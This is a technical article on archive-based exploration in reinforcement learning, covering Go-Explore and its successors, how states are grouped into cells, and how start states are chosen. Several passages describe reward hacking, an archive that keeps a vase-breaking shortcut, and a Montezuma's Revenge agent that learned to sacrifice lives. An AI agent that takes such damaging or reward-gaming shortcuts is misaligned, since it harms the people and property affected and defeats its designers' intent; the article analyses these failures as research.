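# Archive-based exploration in reinforcement learning and its safety implications

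## Why agents fail to find rare rewards

Archive-based exploration is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error. As it learns, the program keeps an archive of the situations it has discovered and a way to reach each one. It returns to one of them, tries new actions from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. The best-known of these methods is Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber AI announced in 2018. They built it for problems in which success is so rare that random behaviour almost never finds it. The method also leads a program to visit as much of its surroundings as it can reach, whether or not the task requires it. This raises safety questions, because some places are harmful and some paths succeed only by luck.

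### The basic terms

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, describes a loop between an agent and an environment. The agent is a program that learns by acting on the environment, which could be a video game or a simulated kitchen. The state is the situation of both at one moment. At each step, a rule called the policy, usually a neural network, picks the next action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. The agent's task is to find the policy with the largest expected (average) sum of rewards over an episode, R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + …, where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.

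Training usually happens in a simulator, a program that imitates the environment. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the very large number of trials that current algorithms need and to the fact that trials in the real world can be dangerous. A simulator can also save its complete state and restore it later, as a player reloads a saved game.

At the start of training, the agent's untrained policy chooses actions more or less at random. When some of these actions happen to earn a reward, the learning algorithm makes them more likely in future. Until one does, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

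### Sparse and deceptive reward

A reward is sparse when an agent acting at random almost never receives it. Ecoffet and colleagues use the example of a household robot that has to find the coffee machine and receives a reward only when it gets there. Until the robot has reached the machine at least once, every attempt scores zero, so the reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from an attempt that made no progress.

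Rewarding progress, the obvious fix, can leave the agent stuck. Suppose the designer rewards the robot for every centimetre by which its straight-line distance to the machine shrinks, but the machine is on the other side of a wall and the door is behind the robot. The robot drives up to the wall and stays there, because any way round begins with steps that reduce its reward. Such a reward is deceptive, meaning that following it step by step leads away from the best outcome. According to the same paper, frequent rewards are also a common cause of reward hacking, in which the agent collects the reward by some unintended and possibly unsafe route, such as driving through the wall.

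Penalties can be deceptive too, even when someone added them for good reasons. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), the first full paper on the method, gives the hypothetical example of a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors and loses reward whenever it damages itself. Early in training, exploring is much more likely to end in damage than in a rescue, so the robot learns to stay put. Something similar happens in the Atari game Pitfall, where a few treasures are scattered over 255 rooms and many actions lose a few points. Ordinary algorithms learn to stand still or move back and forth near the start.

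Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, produced the effect under controlled conditions. He added a small, avoidable penalty for exploratory actions that did not change the best policy. Agents still settled into poor, stationary behaviour, and adding either of the two exploration bonuses he tested got them out of it. This matters for safety because a penalty for harm, though sensible to include in a reward, can also stop an agent from exploring. A method that overcomes the penalty to allow exploration may also weaken the protection against harm.

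### The usual ways to explore

The simplest way to explore is epsilon-greedy exploration, which replaces the policy's choice with a random action a fixed share (epsilon) of the time. Another way is to use a policy that outputs action probabilities and to sample each action from them. Both make the agent's behaviour vary around what it already does.

Intrinsic motivation gives the agent extra reward for reaching states that are new or seldom visited. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general form of the total reward as r = rᵉ + η·rⁱ, where rᵉ is the reward from the environment, rⁱ is the bonus, and η is the bonus's weight, which may shrink during training. In a common version, the bonus is one divided by the square root of the number of visits to the state, so it is 1 at the first visit, 0.5 at the fourth and 0.1 at the hundredth.

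Bonuses give the agent something to learn from before it finds the real reward, and for years they were the standard answer to sparse reward. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a bonus changes what the agent is maximising, which can leave it with a worse policy, and that it can attract the agent to noise. The standard example of such noise is a television showing random static, which always looks new to the agent.

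*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that a count-based bonus can lead an agent to choose noise over learning about its environment. In the paper's example, a machine has an alarm that may ring once or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between an inspection that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and a display that shows random digits and colours. The display follows a known rule, so the agent can learn nothing from it. Over any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the paper's count-based bonus chooses the display. The proof concerns ideal policies in an environment designed to demonstrate this failure, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

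Detachment and derailment arise even when the exploration bonus points in a useful direction, because an agent that is still learning may be unable to follow it. Ecoffet and colleagues introduced both terms in their work on Go-Explore, where they hypothesized that these problems explained why bonus-driven agents did so badly on the hardest games.

### Detachment: losing track of a promising area

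Detachment occurs when an agent loses track of a promising area before exploring it properly. In a thought experiment from the 2019 paper, an agent starts every episode between the entrances of two mazes, one to the west and one to the east. It has visited neither, so it would earn an exploration bonus throughout both.

The agent happens to go west first. The bonus draws it deeper, and over many episodes it learns to cross about half of the maze. The halfway point is now a frontier, a known place from which the agent can still reach undiscovered places. Then random variation takes the agent into the east maze. It keeps finding new bonus there, and its policy adapts to the east. After many more episodes, it has explored the whole east maze and used up the bonus there.

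The agent should now return to the western frontier, because half of the west maze is still unexplored. But its network has trained on the east for so long that it has lost the ability to cross the west, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The agent also collected the bonus along the first half of the west maze on its earlier visits, so although plenty remains in the unexplored half, none is left along the way to guide the agent there. If the agent needed that bonus to find the frontier the first time, it will probably not find it again without one.

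One remedy is to let the bonus for a state grow back with the time since the last visit. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) traces this idea to Dyna-Q+, an agent that Richard Sutton described in 1990. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the agent may then relearn the west, drift off and forget it again, in an endless cycle. They also consider a replay buffer, which is a store of past experience that the network keeps training on. It would have to be very large to still hold the western episodes when they are needed, and large buffers make training unstable. These objections don't prove that either remedy must fail, but both are indirect ways to recover information the algorithm could have stored, namely where the frontier was and how to get there.

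### Derailment: failing to get back

An agent may fail to reach the frontier even when the bonus there is intact and it has learned the way. This failure, called derailment, happens because the random actions meant to help the agent explore also push it off course.

Suppose an agent must take 100 exact actions to reach the frontier of what it has explored, and any random action ruins the attempt. If it acts at random 10 per cent of the time, it arrives with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about once in 38,000 episodes. If it acts at random only 1 per cent of the time, it arrives in 37 per cent of episodes, but it then rarely tries new actions at the frontier, the only place where they would help.

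A common compromise is to start with a large share of random actions and reduce it during training. Ecoffet and colleagues explain in the 2021 paper why this does not solve the problem. The agent cannot reach a distant state that requires precise actions until the share is small. By then it has almost stopped exploring, so it reaches the state reliably but tries little that is new from there.

Policies that output probabilities look more promising. Such a policy could in principle learn to be nearly certain of its action in familiar states and to vary its actions in new ones, as the task requires. In practice, neural networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike their training data, so the policy may vary its actions least in the states that are least familiar. Designers counter this with an entropy bonus, an extra training term that pushes the policy towards more even probabilities.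 But the bonus applies along the whole path, so one large enough to produce adequate exploration at the end also makes the agent stray before it gets there.

The evidence for the two hypotheses is uneven. The two-maze story is an illustration with no measurements behind it. Derailment has some direct support from an experiment with a simulated robot arm, in which the bonus-driven agent discovered how to grasp an object but then had trouble repeating the grasp.

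### The loop

Archive-based exploration answers detachment by keeping a record of promising states outside the policy, and it answers derailment by separating the journey from the exploring. In the form that Ecoffet and colleagues gave it in 2021, the algorithm repeats five steps, beginning with an archive that holds only the starting state:

1. **Choose** an entry from the archive, at random but with a preference for promising ones.
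2. **Return** to the stored state without any deliberate exploration on the way, either by reloading the simulator or by running a policy trained to get there.
3. **Explore** from that state for a limited number of steps, for instance with random actions.
4. **Group** the states met along the way into cells. A cell is a set of similar states that the archive treats as one entry.
5. **Update** the archive: add every new cell with the path that led to it, and replace the stored path to a known cell if the new one is better, meaning that it scores higher or is shorter.

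In the two-maze example, the algorithm adds the halfway point of the west maze to the archive as soon as the agent reaches it. The agent can then spend any length of time in the east maze without losing that point, because the algorithm can choose it from the archive at any time. Ecoffet and colleagues compare bonus-driven search to walking through a dark house with a flashlight, and their own method to switching on the lights room by room.

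Researchers still build on the loop. *TopoExplore* (2026) keeps the archive, the return step and the explore step, and adds one term to the score the algorithm uses to choose cells.

### Five obstacles in a row

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through the rooms of an underground pyramid and collects keys and jewels. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) breaks the route to the first key into five parts: down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a rolling skull and up a third ladder. The probability of getting the key is the product of the probabilities of completing each part. An agent that chooses its actions uniformly at random earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

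In a simplified example, an agent must pass five obstacles in a row to reach a reward, and each exploratory attempt at an obstacle succeeds with probability 0.1. If the agent starts over after every failure, it must pass all five in a single episode. This happens with probability 0.1⁵, so the agent needs 1/0.1⁵ = 100,000 episodes on average.

If the agent saves its progress after each obstacle and always resumes at the furthest saved point, each obstacle takes 10 attempts on average, and all five take 50. This assumes that every attempt ends at the next obstacle, whether the agent passes it or not, and that returning to a saved point never fails.

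An agent that chooses evenly among its stored points wastes some attempts on obstacles it has already passed. At first it has only the starting point, and the first obstacle takes 10 attempts. With two points stored, half of its attempts start from the further one, so the second obstacle takes 20. The remaining three obstacles take 30, 40 and 50, for a total of 150 attempts.

| Method | Average cost, n obstacles, chance p | n = 5, p = 0.1 | n = 10, p = 0.1 |
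|---|---|---|---|
| Start over each time | 1/pⁿ episodes | 100,000 | 10,000,000,000 |
| Resume at the furthest point | n/p attempts | 50 | 100 |
| Choose evenly among stored points | n(n + 1)/(2p) attempts | 150 | 550 |

The gap between the first row and the others is far larger than the gap between the second and the third, so remembering at all matters more here than choosing well. Episodes and attempts are slightly different units, but converting them changes little because 100,000 episodes of starting over contain about 111,000 attempts at single obstacles.

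These assumptions favour the archive. If the agent got past each known obstacle only half the time on its way back, resuming at the furthest point would take 310 episodes instead of 50. Real environments also branch, so an archive fills up with dead ends. If it held 100 useless entries from the start, choosing evenly among all entries would take 5,150 episodes. Both figures are still well below 100,000, but they cover only the first arrival at the reward, and a policy that gets there every time would need further training.

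Salimans and Chen measured a related effect in a toy problem called the blind cliff walk. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other drops it off the cliff and back to the start. The only reward is at the end. When a standard algorithm always began at the start, its training time grew exponentially with the number of states. When episodes began from saved states, at first next to the goal and then gradually further back, training time grew only with the square of that number. The saved states came from a demonstration of the whole path, whereas an archive-based method has to find its own by exploring.

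### Where the idea came from

The archive comes from evolutionary computation, a field in which programs improve a population of candidate solutions by varying them at random and keeping the better ones. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that keeping the better ones can be a mistake. Their example is the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free you must first push them together, which looks like the opposite of progress. A search that rewards only visible progress discards such necessary intermediate steps. Their method, novelty search, first described in 2008, ignores the goal and looks for behaviour unlike any it has already found. In a deceptive maze, it produced robots that reached the goal in significantly fewer trials than a search aimed at the goal. They cautioned that novelty search does not solve every problem.

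*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, an algorithm that brought back selection for quality. The user chooses the features in which solutions may differ, such as the height and weight of a robot. The algorithm divides the space of those features into a grid and keeps the best solution it has found for each square.

Lehman, Clune and Stanley, three of the creators of Go-Explore, announced it on 26 November 2018 in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*. They described it as an enhanced algorithm based on MAP-Elites, and the version in *Nature* followed in 2021. The main change from MAP-Elites is that Go-Explore stores places in the environment along with the paths to them, so each new attempt starts where an earlier one stopped. MAP-Elites typically alters a stored policy slightly and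 runs it again from the beginning, and a small alteration can spoil the skill that made the policy worth storing.

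## Deciding which states count as the same

The loop adds a state to the archive only if the state is new, so the designer must define "new". A full Atari frame has 160 by 210 pixels, and a program that compared frames pixel by pixel would find something new at almost every step. Go-Explore therefore groups states into cells. The choice of cells determines which states the archive discards and where the agent can start from later.

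### Too many cells or too few

Ecoffet and colleagues describe two extremes. At one extreme, every frame is its own cell, so the archive grows for as long as the program runs. The agent then uses its attempts on near-copies, such as the same room with a skull one pixel further left. These copies act like the dead ends in the five-obstacle example.

At the other extreme, all frames share one cell, so the archive never gains a second entry. Until the agent finds a reward, it starts every attempt from the beginning, as if it had no archive. Milder merging also slows exploration. If one cell covers two obstacles, the agent can save its progress only after passing both in a single attempt. With a 0.1 chance of passing each, it passes both with probability 0.1² = 0.01, so it needs 100 attempts on average, compared with 20 if the obstacles had separate cells.

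Both problems occurred in the game Pitfall. Ecoffet and colleagues found in 2019 that, with coarse cells, the search reached about 22 of the 255 rooms and then stalled. With finer cells, it reached up to 30 rooms but ran out of memory.

### Shrinking the picture

The coarse cells come from a procedure that requires no knowledge of the game. The program converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks it to 11 by 8 pixels by averaging, and rounds each pixel's brightness to a whole number from 0 to 8. Two frames belong to the same cell if all 88 numbers match. When a skull moves by one pixel, often none of the numbers change, whereas many change when the player enters a new room.

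No single combination of settings suits every game, or even one game from start to finish. The 2021 version by Ecoffet and colleagues chooses the settings automatically and revises them as it explores. The settings are the width w (at most 160), the height h (at most 210) and the pixel depth d (at most 255). A pixel of brightness b becomes d·b/255, rounded down. With d = 8, brightnesses of 100 and 120 both become 3, and a brightness of 130 becomes 4.

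To compare settings, the program keeps a sample of up to 10,000 recent frames. It sorts the sample into cells under each candidate setting, counts the cells (n), and computes a score:

O = H_n(p) / L(n, T), where L(n, T) = √(|n/T − 1| + 1) and H_n(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n.

T is the target number of cells, a fixed fraction of the sample, and pᵢ is the share of the sample that falls into cell i. H_n is the normalised entropy, which measures how evenly the frames are spread over the cells. With four cells, H_n is 1 if each holds a quarter of the frames, and 0.12 if one holds 97 per cent and the other three hold 1 per cent each. L is 1 when the number of cells equals T and grows as the number moves away from T.

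The effect is easiest to see with a target of 100 cells:

| Cells (n) | Normalised entropy (H_n) | Penalty (L) | Score (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.38 | 0.69 |

The setting with 400 cells spreads the frames more evenly than the one with 100, but it scores much lower because it has four times the target number of cells. The third row shows that the penalty is lopsided. L can grow without limit when there are too many cells, but it never exceeds √2 (about 1.41) when there are too few. The formula therefore protects more strongly against running out of memory than against merging states that should stay separate.

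The program searches for good settings by randomly drawing new values of w, h and d around the best ones so far. When the settings change, it regroups the whole archive, which can make the archive smaller. If more than 50,000 cells remain, it explores for one more round and then regroups the archive again.

The score depends only on how many groups of pictures there are and how evenly the pictures are spread among them, not on reward, what the agent can do next, or what happened on the way. This is a limitation in Pitfall, where Ecoffet and colleagues found that many states look almost identical at full resolution but require different actions. Shrinking the picture can't recover a difference that was already barely visible. They suggested cells that also take earlier states into account.

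### Cells made by hand

Alternatively, a person can list the features that matter. For Montezuma's Revenge, the 2019 cells consisted of the level, the room, the character's position to within a 16-by-16-pixel square, and the rooms where the character had found the keys it was holding. For Pitfall, the room and the position were enough.

Gallouédec and Dellandréa, who later built a version of Go-Explore without cells, report that including a single feature, the keys the agent holds, increases exploration in Montezuma's Revenge by several orders of magnitude. Without this feature, standing at a locked door with a key and standing there without one share an entry, even though the agent can get through the door only with a key.

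Writing such a list requires knowing before the search starts that keys matter, and having a way to detect each feature. In both games, Ecoffet and colleagues located the character by looking for pixels with a red value of 228, and they recognised a new room when the character's position jumped from one edge of the screen to the other. For Pitfall they also had to know that underground passages skip rooms and that the last room connects to the first. None of this is difficult, but it requires prior knowledge of the game.

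In the 2021 work with a simulated robot arm, which had to put an object on a shelf, each cell combined the gripper's position, divided into half-metre cubes, with whether the gripper was touching or grasping the object, whether the object was on the target shelf and, for shelves with doors, the positions of the door and its latch. The program read all of this directly from the simulator. By including grasping, the designers built into the cells their knowledge that it is a step towards the goal.

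### What an entry holds

Ecoffet and colleagues store four things with each cell:

- the full path from the start to the cell;
- the saved state of the simulator at that point, if the simulator can save one;
- the total score along the path;
- the length of the path.

The program also keeps counters for each cell, which affect how often it chooses that cell.

A new path to a known cell replaces the stored one if it has a higher score, or if it has the same score and is shorter. The program then overwrites all four items and resets some of the counters, since the new state may be a better place to explore from.

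An improvement to one cell does not spread to others. Suppose the archive holds a path from A through B to C, and the agent finds a better path to B. The program keeps the old path to C because the new path to B may end in a slightly different state within that cell, and the old actions might no longer lead from there to C.

Each entry therefore describes one state, the latest winner, and the archive keeps no other version of the situation. This is harmless when the versions differ only in the position of a skull, but the program still chooses by score and path length alone when they differ in something important. The rule persists in *TopoExplore*, where each cell also stores the best path that reached it.

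### Latent Go-Explore

In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues listed two possible variants of their method. One would learn the representation of states, and the other would replace separate cells with a continuous measure of how densely the agent has visited each region. *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* (Gallouédec and Dellandréa, 2022) combines the two.

Their method trains a neural network, the encoder, to turn each observation into a short list of numbers called its latent representation. They tried three ways to train it:

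- **Inverse model.** The network sees two successive states and has to work out which action the agent took between them. To do this it needs only those aspects of the state that the agent can influence.
- **Forward model.** The network sees a state and an action and has to predict the next state.
- **Autoencoder.** The network compresses an image and has to reconstruct it. Their version, a VQ-VAE, builds the compressed image from a limited set of learned codes.

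The program then estimates how crowded each visited state's neighbourhood is. The density at a state is k/(n·C·Dᵐ), where n is the number of stored states, m is the number of latent dimensions, C is a constant that depends on m, and D is the distance to the k-th nearest stored state. A large D means the agent has rarely visited anything similar. The program ranks the states from least to most crowded and picks the state of rank R as its next goal with probability (1 − p)^(R−1)·p. In the maze experiment p was 0.05, so the least crowded state had a 5 per cent chance and the tenth had about a 3 per cent chance.

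To reach its goal, the agent follows the path that first led there, broken into subgoals. The program removes subgoals that lie too close together in the latent space. Once the agent arrives, it explores with random actions. The encoder keeps training, so the program recomputes the densities every 5,000 steps in the maze and every 500,000 in the Atari games.

Gallouédec and Dellandréa tested how much of an environment their method, Latent Go-Explore, covers without any reward. They compared it with several other methods, including their own implementation of Go-Explore, which uses simple grid cells and a trained policy for the return step. In the maze, which measures 12 by 12 units, each method had 100,000 steps and ten runs. Latent Go-Explore covered almost the whole maze. Go-Explore covered significantly less, even with an optimised cell size. The other methods, including two that use exploration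 bonuses, did no better than random actions.

They also varied the size and position of Go-Explore's cells in the maze. Small cells made exploration slow because the agent had to visit every one. With large cells, the agent left some areas unexplored. It had visited the cells leading to those areas too rarely to find the way on, but often enough that the program stopped choosing them as targets.

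On a simulated robot arm, again with ten runs, Latent Go-Explore beat every other method. Go-Explore did only slightly better than random actions and never learned to grasp the object. Gallouédec and Dellandréa think Go-Explore did much better on the 2021 robot task mainly because of its carefully designed cells. That is plausible, but the 2021 version also returned to states by reloading the simulator instead of using a policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cells.

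The Atari results are weaker. Over three runs per game, Latent Go-Explore found slightly more cells than Go-Explore in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. In Montezuma's Revenge, both found far fewer than the roughly 5,000 that full Go-Explore finds with hand-made cells and a simulator it can reload.

The learned representation also depends on the designer's judgement. Gallouédec and Dellandréa didn't have to list the features by hand, but they did have to try different training methods and choose the one that worked best in each environment: the forward model for the maze, the inverse model for the robot and the autoencoder for Atari.

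### Recent alternatives

Recent work has not converged on learned grouping. *TopoExplore* (2026) still divides the environment into discrete cells. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) describes a family of Go-Explore methods, including several for language-model agents that add a new state to the archive if it passes a domain-specific redundancy test. A person still has to decide which states count as the same in each domain, but does so through the test instead of the cells.

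*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned representation, based on how states are related in time, to direct the agent towards states whose future is hard to predict. But the method deliberately avoids a memory of individual past states, so it has no archive to organise.

### Harm that the grouping hides

If the cell leaves out a feature such as damage done or fuel left, a safe and a harmful version of the same situation share one entry, and the replacement rule keeps only one of them. This is a deduction from the rule, not an experimental result.

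Suppose a household robot is looking for the coffee machine, and its cells record only its position. It can reach the kitchen door in two states:

| State at the kitchen door | Steps taken | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Vase intact (the robot went round the table) | 40 | 0 |
| Vase broken (the robot drove through it) | 25 | 0 |

Once the robot has found both paths, the program keeps only the destructive one, whichever came first, because the scores are equal and the destructive path is shorter. Every later attempt from the kitchen door starts with the vase broken, so every longer path built on that entry includes the damage.

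A penalty in the reward would help even if the cell still recorded only the position. With a 5-point penalty for breaking the vase, the careful path would score 0 and the destructive path −5, so the archive would keep the careful one. But if the destructive path also picked up a 10-point reward, it would score 5 and the archive would keep it instead. The penalty protects the vase only if the destructive path doesn't earn enough extra reward to outweigh it.

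Hidden features can also damage the search. Suppose a rover can reach the same spot with a full tank and a low score, or with an empty tank and a high score. An archive that ignores fuel keeps only the high-scoring state. The rover can't go any further from there, although the discarded state could have taken it further.

Gallouédec and Dellandréa describe a similar case in Montezuma's Revenge, where the character can reach the foot of a ladder on the route to the first key in two ways. It can jump off a ledge, which is quick but kills it, or take a longer route and survive. Because Go-Explore keeps the shorter path, it can favour the one that ends in death. Gallouédec and Dellandréa argue that it will therefore most likely fail to reach the key. That prediction is too strong for Go-Explore in general, because in 2019 Ecoffet and colleagues used it with cells made from shrunken frames and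 cleared the whole first level in 57 of 100 runs.

Ecoffet and colleagues report that the version of Go-Explore with a trained return policy learned to sacrifice lives in Montezuma's Revenge, either to get past hazards or to return to a room's entrance faster. It often reached the last room of a level with no lives left, and a bug in the game then stopped it from continuing. They fixed this by ending the episode at the first death. The cells did not record the number of lives, so a character with several lives and a character with none could share an archive entry. This may have contributed to the behaviour, but the paper attributes it to the game having no penalty for losing a life. An agent without an archive could learn the same habit from the reward alone.

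Learning the representation would not reliably solve the problem, though this argument too is based on reasoning, not measurement. An inverse model has to identify the agent's latest action, and a vase that broke 20 steps ago does not help with that, so the encoder may drop it. An autoencoder may drop it because it takes up only a few pixels. A forward model is more likely to keep it, since the broken vase will still be there in the next state. None of the three can represent something the agent does not observe, such as the fuel level of a robot without a fuel gauge.

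Latent Go-Explore avoids the overwriting because it chooses goals from stored states and doesn't keep only one state per cell. But it counts a goal as reached when the latent representation of the agent's current state is close enough to the goal's. If the encoding leaves out the vase, the robot can aim for a state where the vase is intact, end up in one where it is broken, and still be counted as having reached the goal.

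The direct fix is to add the missing feature to the cell. The intact and broken vase then have separate entries, and neither can overwrite the other. However, each yes-or-no feature can double the number of cells, so ten of them can multiply the archive's size by 1,024. An unwanted side effect is that breaking the vase now gives the search a new cell to discover and explore from.

A designer could instead change the replacement rule to compare damage first, and score and length only when the damage is equal. The archive would stay the same size, and breaking the vase would not count as a discovery. The robot would lose the destructive version of each situation, which matters only if part of the task requires damage. Both repairs require a way to detect damage, so they cover only the kinds of harm the designer anticipated.

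## Choosing which stored state to explore from

Once the archive holds more than one cell, the program has to choose where to start its next attempt. Resuming at the furthest point was the quickest rule in the five-obstacle example, but a real archive has no single furthest point. The program also can't distinguish a dead end from the way forward before the agent finds a reward, so every selection rule is a guess about where the undiscovered states are.

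### Counting visits

The simplest guess is that the agent has most left to discover around the cells it has seen least. Go-Explore gives every cell a weight, and Ecoffet and colleagues draw cells with a probability proportional to it. The count-based weight is

W = 1/√(C_seen + 1),

where C_seen is the number of times the agent has seen the cell. A cell seen 3 times has a weight of 0.5 and a cell seen 99 times has a weight of 0.1, so the program is five times as likely to choose the first.

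The square root keeps this preference mild. Without it, the ratio would be 25 to 1. The weight also never reaches zero, so the program can always select any cell again. This helps when an obstacle is hard but passable, since random actions may fail there a hundred times and then succeed. However, the program also keeps returning to dead ends. If an archive holds 1,000 cells seen 99 times each and one cell seen 3 times, the program picks the rare cell only about once in 200 draws.

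The 2019 version of Go-Explore could combine three counts: how often the agent had seen a cell, how often the program had chosen it, and how often the program had chosen it since it last led to something new. The last count distinguishes frequently chosen cells that still lead to discoveries from those that no longer do.

Selecting cells by any of these counts assumes that rare cells are promising. A cell may be rare because it lies on the frontier, but it may also be a dead end or a place so dangerous that episodes soon end there.

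### Neighbours, keys and levels

With hand-made cells, the program knows the character's position, keys and level, and the designers used this knowledge in Montezuma's Revenge. In the 2021 version without a return policy, the weight is

0.1^(L − l) · (W + (2 − h)/10 + k).

Here h is the number of horizontal neighbours (0, 1 or 2) that are already in the archive, so a cell at the edge of the known map gains up to 0.2. The key bonus k is 1 for the cell with the most keys at its location and 0 for the others. The cell's level is l, and L is the highest level in the archive.

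The key bonus dominates because W can't exceed 1. Suppose the agent has stood at one spot 99 times with a key and 3 times without one, and both neighbours are known. The version with the key has a weight of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and the version without it has a weight of 0.5, so the program favours the version with the key even though the agent has visited it 33 times as often.

The level factor cuts a cell's weight to a tenth for each level below the highest. Because it applies to each cell separately, a lower level with many cells can still receive most of the draws. If the archive holds 1,000 cells on level 1 and 10 on level 2, with equal weights otherwise, level 1 receives 91 per cent of the draws.

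Ecoffet and colleagues report that considering neighbours greatly improved performance in Montezuma's Revenge. In Pitfall, no such weight was substantially better than W alone. The 2019 settings for Montezuma's Revenge gave visit counts no weight and relied on neighbours, keys and levels.

The neighbour term gives a cell a bonus when an adjacent cell is missing from the archive, but the missing cell may be a wall rather than unexplored space. *TopoExplore* points out that the archive never stores wall positions, so every cell beside a wall keeps its bonus permanently. The program cannot distinguish a cell in front of an unopened door from one in front of a wall.

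### Holes in the explored region

TopoExplore, the method the paper proposes, analyzes the shape of the whole archive with homology, a branch of mathematics that can count the holes in a shape. On a grid, a hole is a connected patch of unvisited cells completely surrounded by visited ones. It could be a room the agent has walked around without entering, or just a solid block.

For each hole, the program finds the rim, meaning the archived cells that border the hole. It also measures the hole's inradius b, the distance from the edge to the deepest point inside. The hole then receives a total bonus of

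α · |A| · b,

where |A| is the number of cells in the archive and α is a constant, tuned to about 4.6. The program divides this bonus among the rim cells and adds each share to that cell's ordinary Go-Explore score.

A rim cell's share depends on how many attempts at the hole the program has made from it. After u attempts, the cell's weight is proportional to (1 + u)^(−0.293), so untried cells get slightly more. After 8 attempts, the cell loses its share. When every rim cell has lost its share, the program marks the hole as sealed and stops assigning it any weight.

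For example, a hole of 3 by 3 cells in an archive of 100 cells has an inradius of 2 and a rim of 12 cells. Its total bonus is therefore about 919, or 77 for each rim cell at the start. If the hole is solid, the program wastes at most 12 × 8 = 96 bonus-driven attempts on it.

Multiplying by |A| counteracts the dilution that made the rare cell so unlikely to be chosen from the archive of 1,000. The paper proves, for a simplified grid world, that Go-Explore's chance of entering a particular closed room on its next attempt is at most a constant divided by |A|. In TopoExplore, this chance stops shrinking once the program detects the hole and rules out the useless rim cells.

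The experiments show a clear gain where the environment contains such rooms and none in the two Atari games:

| Task | Measure | TopoExplore | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 grid worlds not used for tuning | Worlds where it found the goal | 167 | 152 |
| The same, where both found the goal | Median steps needed | 126,000 | 186,000 |
| Open field with 6 rooms, 5 runs | Runs that entered every room | 5 | 1 |
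| Open field with 8 rooms, 5 runs | Runs that entered every room | 5 | 2 |
| Spiral with 8 rooms, 30 runs | Runs that entered every room | 0 | 0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, 50 runs | Median best score | 27,500 | 30,000 |
| Pitfall, 10 runs | Median rooms found | 67 | 67 |

The difference in Montezuma's Revenge is well within chance (p = 0.70). In the spiral, the hard part is getting through tight corridors to reach the rooms. A variant that also rewards bottlenecks, such as doorways, entered all eight rooms in 28 of 30 runs.

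TopoExplore found the goal in 16 grid worlds where Go-Explore failed, and Go-Explore found it in one where TopoExplore failed. This is solid evidence that TopoExplore succeeds more often in these worlds, but weaker evidence that homology is the reason. The program gave the bonus only to cells next to floor that the agent had seen but not visited. Plain Go-Explore's score ignores this information, so some of the gain may come from the extra information rather than from the holes. TopoExplore also saved little computing time. In the median world, Go-Explore needed 1.33 times as many steps, but TopoExplore took 1.27 times as long to run the same number of steps.

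In Montezuma's Revenge, almost every hole inside a room was a platform or a wall. The bonus determined 83,819 selections on the first level, and 1.9 per cent of them led into the hole. The paper then treated whole rooms as the cells of a larger map. In 7 of 100 runs, the agent surrounded a room before entering it, and the program then chose the surrounding rooms for 33 to 45 per cent of its selections. In six of these runs the surrounded room was room 12, and in five of those six the agent entered it 186,000 to 853,000 frames sooner than in the matching run without the bonus. Such cases were too rare to affect the score.

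Another variant scored higher than Go-Explore, with a median of 36,000 against 31,400 over 200 runs. It gave extra weight to cells near doors and to cells where the agent held a key, and according to the logs, most of the gain came from those cues. This is consistent with the results of the hand-made key bonus from 2021. Running plain Go-Explore with the same cues would show whether they explain the gain, but nobody has done this.

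The selection rule also seems to affect how useful an explorer's routes are as training data. In the paper, several explorers searched simulated homes, and a navigation policy was trained on each one's successful searches. In homes it had never seen, the policy found the object in 18 per cent of episodes when trained on the hole-seeking explorer's routes, compared with 13 per cent for an explorer that chose at random from the same candidates and 15 per cent for one that always went to the nearest frontier. Results for the three did not clearly differ when the policy had to find unfamiliar kinds of object.

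### Predicting what exploration would find

*Planning Goals for Exploration* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) ranks goals by a prediction of what the agent would find next, whereas counts and holes describe where the agent has been. Its method, PEG, is for an agent that explores without a task and must later reach goals it did not know in advance. The agent learns a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the state to reach as an input. It also learns a world model, a neural network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions.

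Before each episode, PEG proposes many goals and tests them in the world model:

1. It runs the current policy towards a proposed goal g and notes the state s_T where the policy actually ends up.
2. It estimates the exploration value V(s_T), the total intrinsic reward that the agent would collect by exploring from s_T, with later rewards counting for less.
3. It repeats this for other goals, picks the goal with the highest expected V(s_T), and runs the episode in the real environment.

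The intrinsic reward is high where several world models, trained side by side, disagree about what will happen.

A goal's value for exploration depends on where the agent ends up when it tries to reach that goal, which may be somewhere else. An agent early in training that aims for an unseen corner of a maze may only wander into a familiar passage. Ranking goals by novelty ignores this, but PEG takes it into account. PEG sometimes set physically impossible goals, such as a point inside a wall, because trying to reach them took the agent somewhere useful.

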